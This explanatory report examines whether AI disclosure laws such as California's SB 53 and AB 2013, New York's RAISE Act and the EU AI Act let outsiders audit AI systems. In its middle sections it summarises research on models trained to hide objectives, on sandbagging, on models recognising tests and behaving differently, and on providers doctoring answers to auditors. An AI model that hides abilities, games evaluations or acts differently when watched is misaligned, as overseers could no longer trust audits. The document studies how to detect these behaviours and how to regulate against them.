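# Can Disclosure Laws Give Outsiders Real Access to Audit AI Systems?

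## What is the difference between disclosing information about an AI system and letting someone audit it?

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide on loans, employers to sort job applicants, and social media companies to choose what people see. The companies that build these systems know more than outsiders about how they work and where they go wrong, because outsiders know mostly what the companies publish. Legislatures in Europe and the United States have tried to narrow this gap with disclosure laws, which require a provider to publish information about its system or file it with a public office. These laws do not necessarily let anyone check the information. Checking it requires an audit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies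 and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

Suppose a bank uses a model to score household loan applications based on income, debts, payment history and postcode, and approves everyone above a cut-off. A disclosure law might make the bank publish a two-page summary giving the model's purpose, the kinds of data it uses, and a statement that the bank tested it for bias against ethnic minorities and found none. This summary is useful because it commits the bank to a claim, and a regulator may be able to punish the bank if the claim is false. But readers cannot learn from it which applicants the bank tested the model on, how large a gap it would have counted as bias, or whether the model it tested is the one now in use.

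### Disclosure, transparency, explanation and audit

Disclosure is the bank's act of handing over information, and transparency is the condition that act should bring about. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. The law review article *Targeted Transparency* (2022) points out that writers often blur the two terms. An explanation describes how the system reached a result in terms a person can follow, such as "your debts exceed half your income".

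Verma and colleagues distinguish transparency and explainability from auditability, the capacity of a system to be independently evaluated against set standards. A system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. For example, the bank could publish nothing and still let an examiner inspect its model and files under a confidentiality agreement. Conversely, it could post the model's entire code online without anyone who has the skill to read it ever looking at it.

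Audits differ by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a bank's own staff examine its model. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when a bank inspects the software firm that sold it a model. A third-party audit is done by someone independent of both the provider and its customers. The literature disagrees about whether this includes auditors hired by the company they examine. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reserve "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire, and call an independent firm that the company pays "external". Brundage and colleagues count the hired firm as a third party as long as it is truly independent. Their broader usage matches financial auditing, where a company pays the accountants who audit it, but it leaves open how independent a paid examiner can be.

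Independent auditors usually know less about a system than the company's own assessors. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, acknowledged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal assessors benefit from their access to relevant material, and that internal evaluation was the more mature practice. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, partly because companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. Third-party auditing tries to combine an outsider's judgement with something like an insider's view, so it depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to see.

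### What each kind of access shows

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. At the bank, the auditor could invent 1,000 applications and submit each one twice, changing only the postcode. Suppose the model approves 600 (60%) with a postcode from the richer district and 450 (45%) with one from the poorer district. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio, a standard measure in bias testing, of 0.75. The bank cannot easily dismiss this result, because it comes from the model that decides on loans. For that reason, Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit and compare it to crash-testing a car.

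Auditors who can only give a system inputs and see its outputs miss a lot. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can try every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a bank runs a fraud filter ahead of its scoring model, an auditor who sees "declined" cannot tell which of the two caused it. A model may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

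White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals and run or modify it freely. The internals include its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). If the bank's model is an old-fashioned scorecard, the auditor can learn almost everything about how it decides from the weights, which are the points it deducts for things like a missed payment or a postcode. If it is a neural network with millions of weights, no single weight means much, and the auditor has to experiment, for instance by tracing which small changes to an application flip the decision, or by retraining a copy without postcodes. Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, such as seeing the score of 638 behind the word "declined".

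Contextual access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, lets an auditor examine the training data, logs and internal documents behind a model and interview staff. Logs record how the bank treated real applicants, including which version of the model scored them and when a loan officer overruled it. Training data can reveal a problem that querying the model would not explain. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so its data contain little evidence about the creditworthiness of a group its officers turned away for years. Documents and interviews may show that the bank ran an earlier bias test, disliked the result and ran another.

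Training records can reveal a lot about a system, as a case from Facebook shows. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, one formula behind its News Feed gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. The company detected the problem in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have seen the weighting and asked for a justification. But records alone are not enough to characterise a model, since the same training data can produce many different models depending on later choices. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need the trained model first, that any further access should depend on the question, and that access to the whole pipeline is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues want white-box and contextual access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny.

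Researchers define the access labels differently. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026) sorts access much as Casper and colleagues do. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) puts training data under white-box access and logs under grey-box, while Cen and Alur's white-box auditor sees source code but usually not training data. A statute or contract that promises "white-box access" therefore leaves it largely unclear what an auditor can see unless it lists the items.

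### Four outsiders with different powers

A hired auditor gets access through a contract and may see more than any other outsider, but the contract also sets limits. The bank's consultant, for example, might be allowed to read every file but not to publish any of it. Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers grant non-public access mostly through custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

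Unlike the consultant, a regulator can have the legal power to demand records and impose a penalty, but it may not have staff who can make sense of a scoring model.

Academics and journalists choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they usually work without inside access to the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that external researchers often depend on black-box interaction and that competition is making companies more restrictive. Such work can still matter a great deal. The news outlet ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of colour. Verma and colleagues treat that investigation as a landmark of AI auditing. ProPublica could publicise its finding, but it could not make a court stop using the tool.

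A rejected loan applicant wants a reason and perhaps a remedy. Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may have a right to an explanation. But an explanation of one decision is of little use for finding a pattern across many. The applicant can learn that her debts counted against her, but not that people with the same debts in another postcode got their loans.

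*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) separates the right to information from the power to sanction, and describes a chain in which one party inspects and another punishes. An auditor who cannot impose fines can still be useful, provided the findings reach someone who can.

### How disclosure should produce accountability

The theory behind disclosure laws is older than AI. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen "targeted transparency" policies, including those for company accounts, nutritional labels and school report cards. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, call the mechanism an "action cycle". Government compels a company to publish facts in a standard format. Users notice the facts, understand them and change their choices. The company notices the change and improves its product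 or conduct to keep their business. Sometimes a third party, such as a consumer group, reads the facts on users' behalf or presses the case in politics.

Disclosure works only if the information is accurate, reaches someone able to judge it, and leads to some action.

In this theory, audits check whether disclosed information is accurate. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) observed in *Transparency Policies* that American factories reported their toxic pollution, but there was no system for auditing the figures, so no one knew for sure how accurate or complete they were. Los Angeles restaurants, by contrast, display a hygiene grade of A, B or C, which is credible because a government inspector has been in the kitchen. The bank's two-page summary is more like the factory reports than the restaurant grade.

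A capable audience is just as necessary. *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Fung and colleagues regard substantial penalties for false or missing reports as essential, because companies have many reasons to minimise or distort what they must reveal.

Politics works against all three. The burden of disclosure falls on a few companies while the benefits are spread over a large public, so the companies have more reason to lobby. According to *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, many schemes start as hurried compromises after a scandal and are then neglected. Some still improve, as US financial reporting did when it became broader and more accurate over seven decades, mostly in jumps after crises.

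### The critics, and the cases that worked

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure is an unsound way to regulate. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they located several hundred disclosure statutes in three American states and surveyed the empirical research on whether they work. They concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". For it to succeed, lawmakers must pick the right facts, companies must assemble and convey them properly, and ordinary people must read, understand and use them, often while making a decision they have never faced before. In lending, one of their main examples, federal law has required lenders to state interest rates and fees since 1968, and an Illinois statute has them describe the treatment of prepaid interest in a sentence most readers can't understand. They add that disclosure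 can displace better regulation.

Much of this argument concerns inexperienced people signing forms. It applies less to a technical report that a bank files with a regulator, whose staff are employed to read it. The argument about companies' incentives still applies. NTIA recorded a software industry group's warning that requiring companies to publish internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. The group had an interest in saying so, but a bank that must publish every bias test does have a reason to run fewer.

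In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the idea that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. Several of their ten limits to transparency apply directly to disclosure laws. Exposure changes nothing if the exposed party can safely ignore it. A company can hide a revealing document among thousands of unimportant ones. Systems also keep changing, so even the full code and data show a system at only one moment. Their argument is a problem for auditors too. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with total access to the design could not say precisely where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford want investigators to look across a system, at the people and institutions around the code, instead of only inside it. At the bank, that means examining the loan officers and the complaints desk as well as the model. This is a reason to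 value contextual access, though no kind of access guarantees understanding.

Some disclosure schemes did change behaviour, contrary to the claim that they generally fail. Eric Orts, in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, points to fuel-economy figures, greenhouse gas reporting and securities regulation, though he mostly asserts their success rather than measuring it. Weil and colleagues cite research showing that some chemical companies took steps to reduce toxic pollution once they had to report it, before the public and press had responded.

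Mortgage lending is the closest case to the bank with its scoring model. A 1975 US law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, makes banks disclose their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) explains that regulators can weigh those figures when a bank asks permission to merge. Community groups also use them to identify discriminatory practices. The scheme did not let anyone inspect how a bank reached its decisions. It had standardised numbers, organised groups that read them and a regulator that could withhold something the banks wanted. Most of the failed disclosure schemes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider collect lack at least one of these.

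### A test of real access

Several lists of what makes an audit credible already exist. Casper and colleagues cite one from earlier work by Deborah Raji and co-authors, who found that algorithmic audits tend to fall short on scope, independence, level of access, professionalism and public disclosure of methods and results. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, asks whether the company controls which systems come under examination, what questions the examiner may put, and how far the findings become public. Neither list includes the consequence that the theory of disclosure requires. With that added, five questions can separate real access from paperwork, whether the access comes from a statute or from a private agreement:

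1. Who gets in: a hired firm, a regulator, a researcher, an affected person, or nobody?
2. To what do they get access: a published summary, a query interface, the model's internals, or the records and staff around it?
3. Who chooses the examiner, and who sets the questions?
4. What may the examiner publish, and can the company delay or edit it?
5. What follows from a bad finding: a fine, a compulsory repair, withdrawal of the system, or nothing?

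Suppose the bank picks a consultant and gives her a test account for a week. She can only query the model, she needs the bank's approval to publish her report, and the bank doesn't have to respond to it. The bank can still truthfully announce that an outside expert has examined its model, and it can go on scoring applicants exactly as before.

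## How much access does an audit need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on what they are trying to find out. The bank's consultant, with her week on a test account, might well discover that the model approves fewer people from one district, but she would struggle to tell if the bank had doctored the answers it sent her. Researchers used to argue about access mostly from principle, but more recently they have begun to measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

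### The case for looking inside

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the fullest case against relying on queries, largely by listing what auditors can do with a model's internals. Auditors can find failures more effectively, because they can calculate how each small change in the input would affect the output and use the results to search for an input that makes the model fail. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude-2, two leading models of the time, by developing them on openly available models and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor with the weights can also retrain a copy on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability the developer suppressed comes back.

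Queries also have a logical limit. They can show that a failure exists, but even ten thousand harmless answers don't prove that the next one will be harmless. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. With only queries, an auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to the internals would also let the auditor check them for any trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal. Finding none would be much better evidence that the chatbot treats both alike than finding no pandering in the conversations. They conceded that the tools for reading internals were imperfect, and that nobody knew how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

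Lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act in 2021, Google wrote that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. To address concerns about leaks, they suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's servers, through an interface that stops them from copying the weights, or in a secure room on site.

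Their paper surveyed techniques, so it could not measure how much each level of access improves an audit. Cen and Alur also did not settle when an auditor needs more than the ability to query a system.

### Why data can matter more than weights

Suppose the consultant wants to know whether the bank approves people from two districts at different rates. She takes *n* applicants from each district and runs them through the model. Even if the true rates are equal, the two results will differ a little by luck. When both rates are near *p*, the typical size of that chance difference (its standard error) is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Auditors usually want at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of catching a real gap. For that, the gap *d* has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, and solving for *n* gives the number of applicants she needs from each district:

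*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

For a gap of 5 percentage points near a 50% approval rate, this comes to 16 × 0.25/0.0025, or 1,600 people per district. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a 10-point gap takes 400 people per district and a 1-point gap takes 40,000. If she can test only 100 applicants from each district through the test account, she can't reliably find a gap smaller than 20 points.

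The weights might show that the bank deducts 30 points for a missed payment, but not how many people in each district have missed one, and the approval rates depend on both. With her own copy of the model, she could run it as often as she liked, but she would still need data on 3,200 realistic applicants, which only the bank has. For this question, a large file of past applications would be more useful to her than the weights.

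### An experiment with access, data and compute

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this kind of trade-off directly. They trained neural networks, which they call probes, to play the auditor. Each probe learned from examples where the researchers knew the right answer, and then faced examples it had not met. The researchers varied three resources together:

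- **Access** started with the model's final output, then added its raw score, and then its hidden layers (the successive sets of values a network computes between input and output), working inwards from the output.
- **Data** was the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe, counted in parameters.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds and drew contour lines through combinations that performed equally well. The lines show when an auditor can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another.

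The first task was close to the consultant's. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each of which turned five numbers into a yes or no, to have a wide range of fairness gaps between two groups. A probe then estimated a classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries. For probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that a fairness gap is just a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

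For the second task, the researchers simulated a cheating provider, using 1,500 similar classifiers. The provider sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to be as similar as possible but with the opposite decision and about the same confidence. In the bank example, the bank would decline an applicant from the poorer district but show the auditor the approval of an almost identical applicant. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen doctored answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

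Probes given only the yes or no scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor who could see every layer would often have missed the cheating. More queries stopped helping much after about 100. The result also depends on how careful the cheat is. When the substitute was not required to have similar confidence, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

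The third task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. In each transcript a user asked whether a simple statement was true, and a separate instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to decide whether the reply was a lie. These are the average scores across the four models for the largest probes:

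| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored slightly higher than probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access also varied between models. From the reply text alone, smaller probes with 3,000 transcripts already scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra data could make up for missing hidden layers. A legal access requirement based on tests of one model could therefore be too strict or too weak for another.

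The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On Llama and Mistral, they did no better than guessing in one new setting, where a user stated a harmful purpose and the model picked a different answer from the one it normally gave. For probes with hidden layers, more training transcripts made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse on average, perhaps because the probes overfit to the original kind. Poor performance on new kinds of lies is a serious problem for a real auditor, who does not know in advance what kind to look for.

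### What the experiment changes in the argument

Goyal and colleagues' results support Casper and colleagues where a provider or a model is concealing something, but they count against a general rule that more access makes a better audit. To find a gap in outcomes, an auditor should usually ask for more cases before asking for more access. In detecting lies, most of the benefit of access came from a single layer of the model, which a company could expose through an interface without handing over the weights.

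The experiment has large limitations, though. The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny, and the probes in the first task trained on 1,155 other models whose true fairness gaps were already known, which no working auditor could do. Better auditing methods might also get more out of the same resources, so the scores are a lower limit on what is possible. The probes could only read values that the model had computed. They could not retrain the model or see its training data, logs or internal documents, so much of the access that Casper and colleagues wanted remains untested.

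Work on medical models supports the same conclusion for small networks. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and four other language models audit small networks that make clinical predictions. Auditors that could only query the networks did as well as auditors that had the weights, provided they could run calculations. But query access can still be extensive. In a follow-up test, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), the auditor received a precise numerical score for any input it chose, whereas a rejected loan applicant learns only the decision.

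### Hunting for hidden behaviour

Finding a problem that nobody has described is harder than measuring a known one, such as a fairness gap. Researchers study this by planting a problem in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), one belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The researchers then trained the model to hide all this and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that those teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only query access.

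This is probably the best-known evidence for deep access, but it comes from only one model and four teams. The successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found less benefit from white-box tools. It tested an auditor on 56 purpose-built language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of inventing citations. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it could make ten guesses about each target. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as raw text instead of replying as an assistant. Tools that read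 or altered the target's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models trained harder not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

A black-box method can work where white-box tools don't. One model had a planted tendency to praise the work of anyone from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. But when the agent made the model write the *user's* next message, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed the clue. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

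These results don't overturn those of the 2025 game. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but failed to guess correctly from it, so the scores partly measure the agent's skill. Chat access alone is also not enough for their black-box tools, because the auditor must be able to write the start of the model's reply or bypass the chat format altogether. A contract that grants "query access" may not allow either.

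Retraining the model, which Casper and colleagues also recommended, has had partial success. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities on tests. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internals, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that were not hiding anything. In a second round of 80 person-hours, they could also retrain the models, and they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. But the other models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

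The outsiders who investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI in 2026 had six days, which limited them as much as their access did. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which proposes graded levels of access for outside evaluators, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) consider at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most of the gravest risks.

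### When the provider or the model recognises the test

All black-box testing assumes that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. A provider that can identify the auditor's queries can answer them differently without changing its model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam ads, and Meta avoided the expense of checking its advertisers systematically.

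A provider can cheat this way with very few false answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that the minimum is the part of the gap it needs to hide multiplied by the number of people in the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, a provider can hide one percentage point by changing two answers. Suppose the bank's true gap is 5 points, and the auditor tolerates 1 point and tests 1,600 people from each district. The bank has to hide 4 points, so it must change 64 of the 3,200 answers.

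The auditor can check for changed answers by including cases where she already knows the model's real answer, perhaps obtained earlier through the ordinary customer channel. With 20 such cases that the bank can't tell from the rest, she has about a one in three chance of catching at least one of the 64 changes. With 100, she has an 87% chance. Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger defence. The provider must answer a much larger set of cases and commit to its answers, and the auditor then uses cryptography to read only the ones she wants, without revealing which they are. To be safe, the provider has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. The method assumes that a regulator can force the provider to take part.

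It also matters who chooses the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work showing that a company can pick a sample that looks fair and still closely resembles the full, biased set of cases. Testing the 3,200 applicants is therefore much less valuable if the auditor lets the bank select them.

With language models, the same problem can arise even when the provider is honest, because the model may detect the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model in each company's family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internals of six openly available models also distinguish test prompts from real ones. A model that behaves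 well only when it detects a test would pass a black-box audit and then behave differently with customers.

How often this happens is much less certain. Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five models' rates of compliance with requests changed by more than one percentage point.

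Deeper access gives an auditor some ways to check whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the model internals associated with recognising a test, and the model's behaviour on safety tests changed. An auditor who can make such changes can see whether good results depend on the model recognising the test. Logs of real use offer another check, since neither a bank nor a model can tailor a decision to an audit that nobody has yet announced. The auditor then has to make sure the logs are complete and unedited.

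## What do AI transparency laws make providers reveal, and can an outsider check it?

AI disclosure laws mostly require providers to produce documents. The four that matter most to developers of large models are SB 53 and AB 2013 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, and Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act. None gives researchers, journalists or hired auditors the right to query a model, inspect its weights or read its logs.

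| Law | What the developer produces | Who receives it | What the developer may withhold | Who may check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Safety framework; report on each new model; incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The public gets the first two, a state office the rest | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | No right of inspection; the attorney general can sue |
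| RAISE Act (January 2027) | Nearly the same, plus a statement of who owns the company | The same split | The same | The same, with a dedicated state office |
| AB 2013 (January 2026) | Description of training data | The public | Anything beyond a "high-level summary" | Nobody |
| AI Act, Article 53 (August 2025) | Technical documentation; guide for businesses that build on the model; copyright policy; training-data summary | Regulators on request; those businesses; the public gets the summary | Most technical detail, from the public | The European Commission, under other articles |

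### What a developer must publish under SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. It deals only with catastrophic risk, so it would not cover a biased loan model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

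Each large developer has to publish a frontier AI framework, its own account of how it assesses and limits these risks. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the security of its weights and the use of outside assessors. The law sets no standard for the answers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said in a September analysis that developers simply have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

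Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone build a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the score passes a threshold. When it releases a model, it must publish a report summarising the test, the result and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer could write that the model scored below the threshold and that an outside firm took part. A reader would not learn whether the firm had the model for two days or two months, whether it tested the version now on sale, or whether its contract let it disagree in public.

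An earlier draft would have required answers to most of those questions. According to the committee's July 2025 analysis, the developer would have had to disclose the time and extent of the outsider's access before release, whether the outsider was independent, and any limits the developer had placed on the assessment or on what the outsider could tell the public and the government. The final act has only the phrase about "extent".

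A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by stating that it used none. If it promises outside testing in its framework, it has to keep that promise, because failing to follow the framework is a violation. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. A developer can also drop a promise later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The act doesn't name anyone entitled to read the full text. The attorney general could presumably obtain it in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect the developer.

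Some of the most useful information never reaches the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's public records law exempts both these summaries and reports of safety incidents.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

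### New York's version

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, as printed by the State Senate, repeats most of SB 53 word for word, including the clause on third-party evaluators and the right to redact. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Each repeat violation in New York can cost a developer up to $3 million.

New York also creates an office for the act inside its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and charges developers for its running costs. Developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners, and they need its agreement to any unusual timetable for their confidential risk summaries. California lets developers set their own timetable if it is reasonable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for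 Frontier AI Developers* (2026), describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. A funded regulator that can write rules is better placed to question a vague framework than an emergency agency that receives summaries, though nobody can yet know how the department will use its powers.

### Laws on training data

AB 2013 covers many more companies than SB 53 because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue. According to a legislative digest on CalMatters, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022 must post documentation about the data used to train it. The law requires a high-level summary of the data, including its sources, approximate size, collection dates, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it. The summary must also state whether the data includes copyrighted work, personal information, or synthetic data,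 which is data generated by another program.

An outsider can check a little of this by querying the model. If the model recites several pages of a novel, the novel was very probably in its training data, but a model can also fail to recite a book it was trained on. Access to the data would settle the matter, but AB 2013 does not give it to anyone. The law also contains no penalty of its own, yet Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block it.

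The European Union's AI Act gives regulators and businesses different information about general-purpose models. Article 53 requires providers to write technical documentation covering a model's architecture, training process, data sources, computing and energy use, and evaluation results. Providers give this documentation to regulators on request, under confidentiality rules. A business that builds a product on the model receives a separate guide to what the model can and cannot do. If the bank from the earlier examples bought a language model to answer customers' questions, it would get the guide but not the technical documentation.

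The public receives a summary of the training data, on a form that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers use it to name large public datasets and the top 10% of web domains they scraped, measured by how much content they took from each. Small companies may list fewer domains. These details are more specific than anything AB 2013 requires, and they give some outsiders a way to object. A newspaper that finds its website missing from the list can check its own server records for visits by the provider's crawler, the program that copies web pages, but it cannot see what the provider did with the pages.

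Developers of free, open-source models with public weights do not have to write the technical file, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. Outsiders can inspect an exempt model's weights, so they have white-box access without the documents.

Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand further information from a provider and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

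### How the audit duties disappeared

California's legislature considered mandatory audits twice. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to retain a third-party auditor to assess their compliance. A new state board would have set auditing standards, and the attorney general could have asked for unredacted copies of a developer's records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he did not single out the audit clause. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He said this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous.

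Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who recommended "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They favoured transparency but argued that it was not enough, even when companies are honest, because a company can only disclose what it knows. Developers alone do not know enough about the risks of such a new technology. Outside assessors would be more numerous and varied, and would look for problems the developer had not thought of. The group wanted assessors with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. An auditor hired by the developer, as SB 1047 would have required, would not have qualified.

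Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did not require audits at first. In July 2025 he agreed to add a requirement starting in 2030. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Under the amendment, developers would have had to give independent auditors everything they needed to judge whether the company had followed its own safety protocol each year, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge.

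The committee also addressed the main objection, that hardly anyone was ready to do the audits. Commenters on the experts' draft report had cited an immature market, a lack of standards, and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. The committee replied that four years would give the market time to grow, and that the state should encourage markets that serve the public when ordinary demand does not. The complaint about access is partly circular, since a legal duty to admit auditors would have removed much of the difficulty.

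Even under this clause, the public would have seen only anonymised findings combined across all developers. Each developer would have kept its full audit report and sent the attorney general a high-level summary.

The audit clause had been removed by September. The committee's later analysis lists the removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't explain who had objected to audits or why. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved assessments of internal use from public websites to confidential filings. Three business groups still complained that a company could pay $1 million for a paperwork error, and that hackers or foreign governments might steal the confidential summaries. Anthropic supported the bill and praised its use of disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

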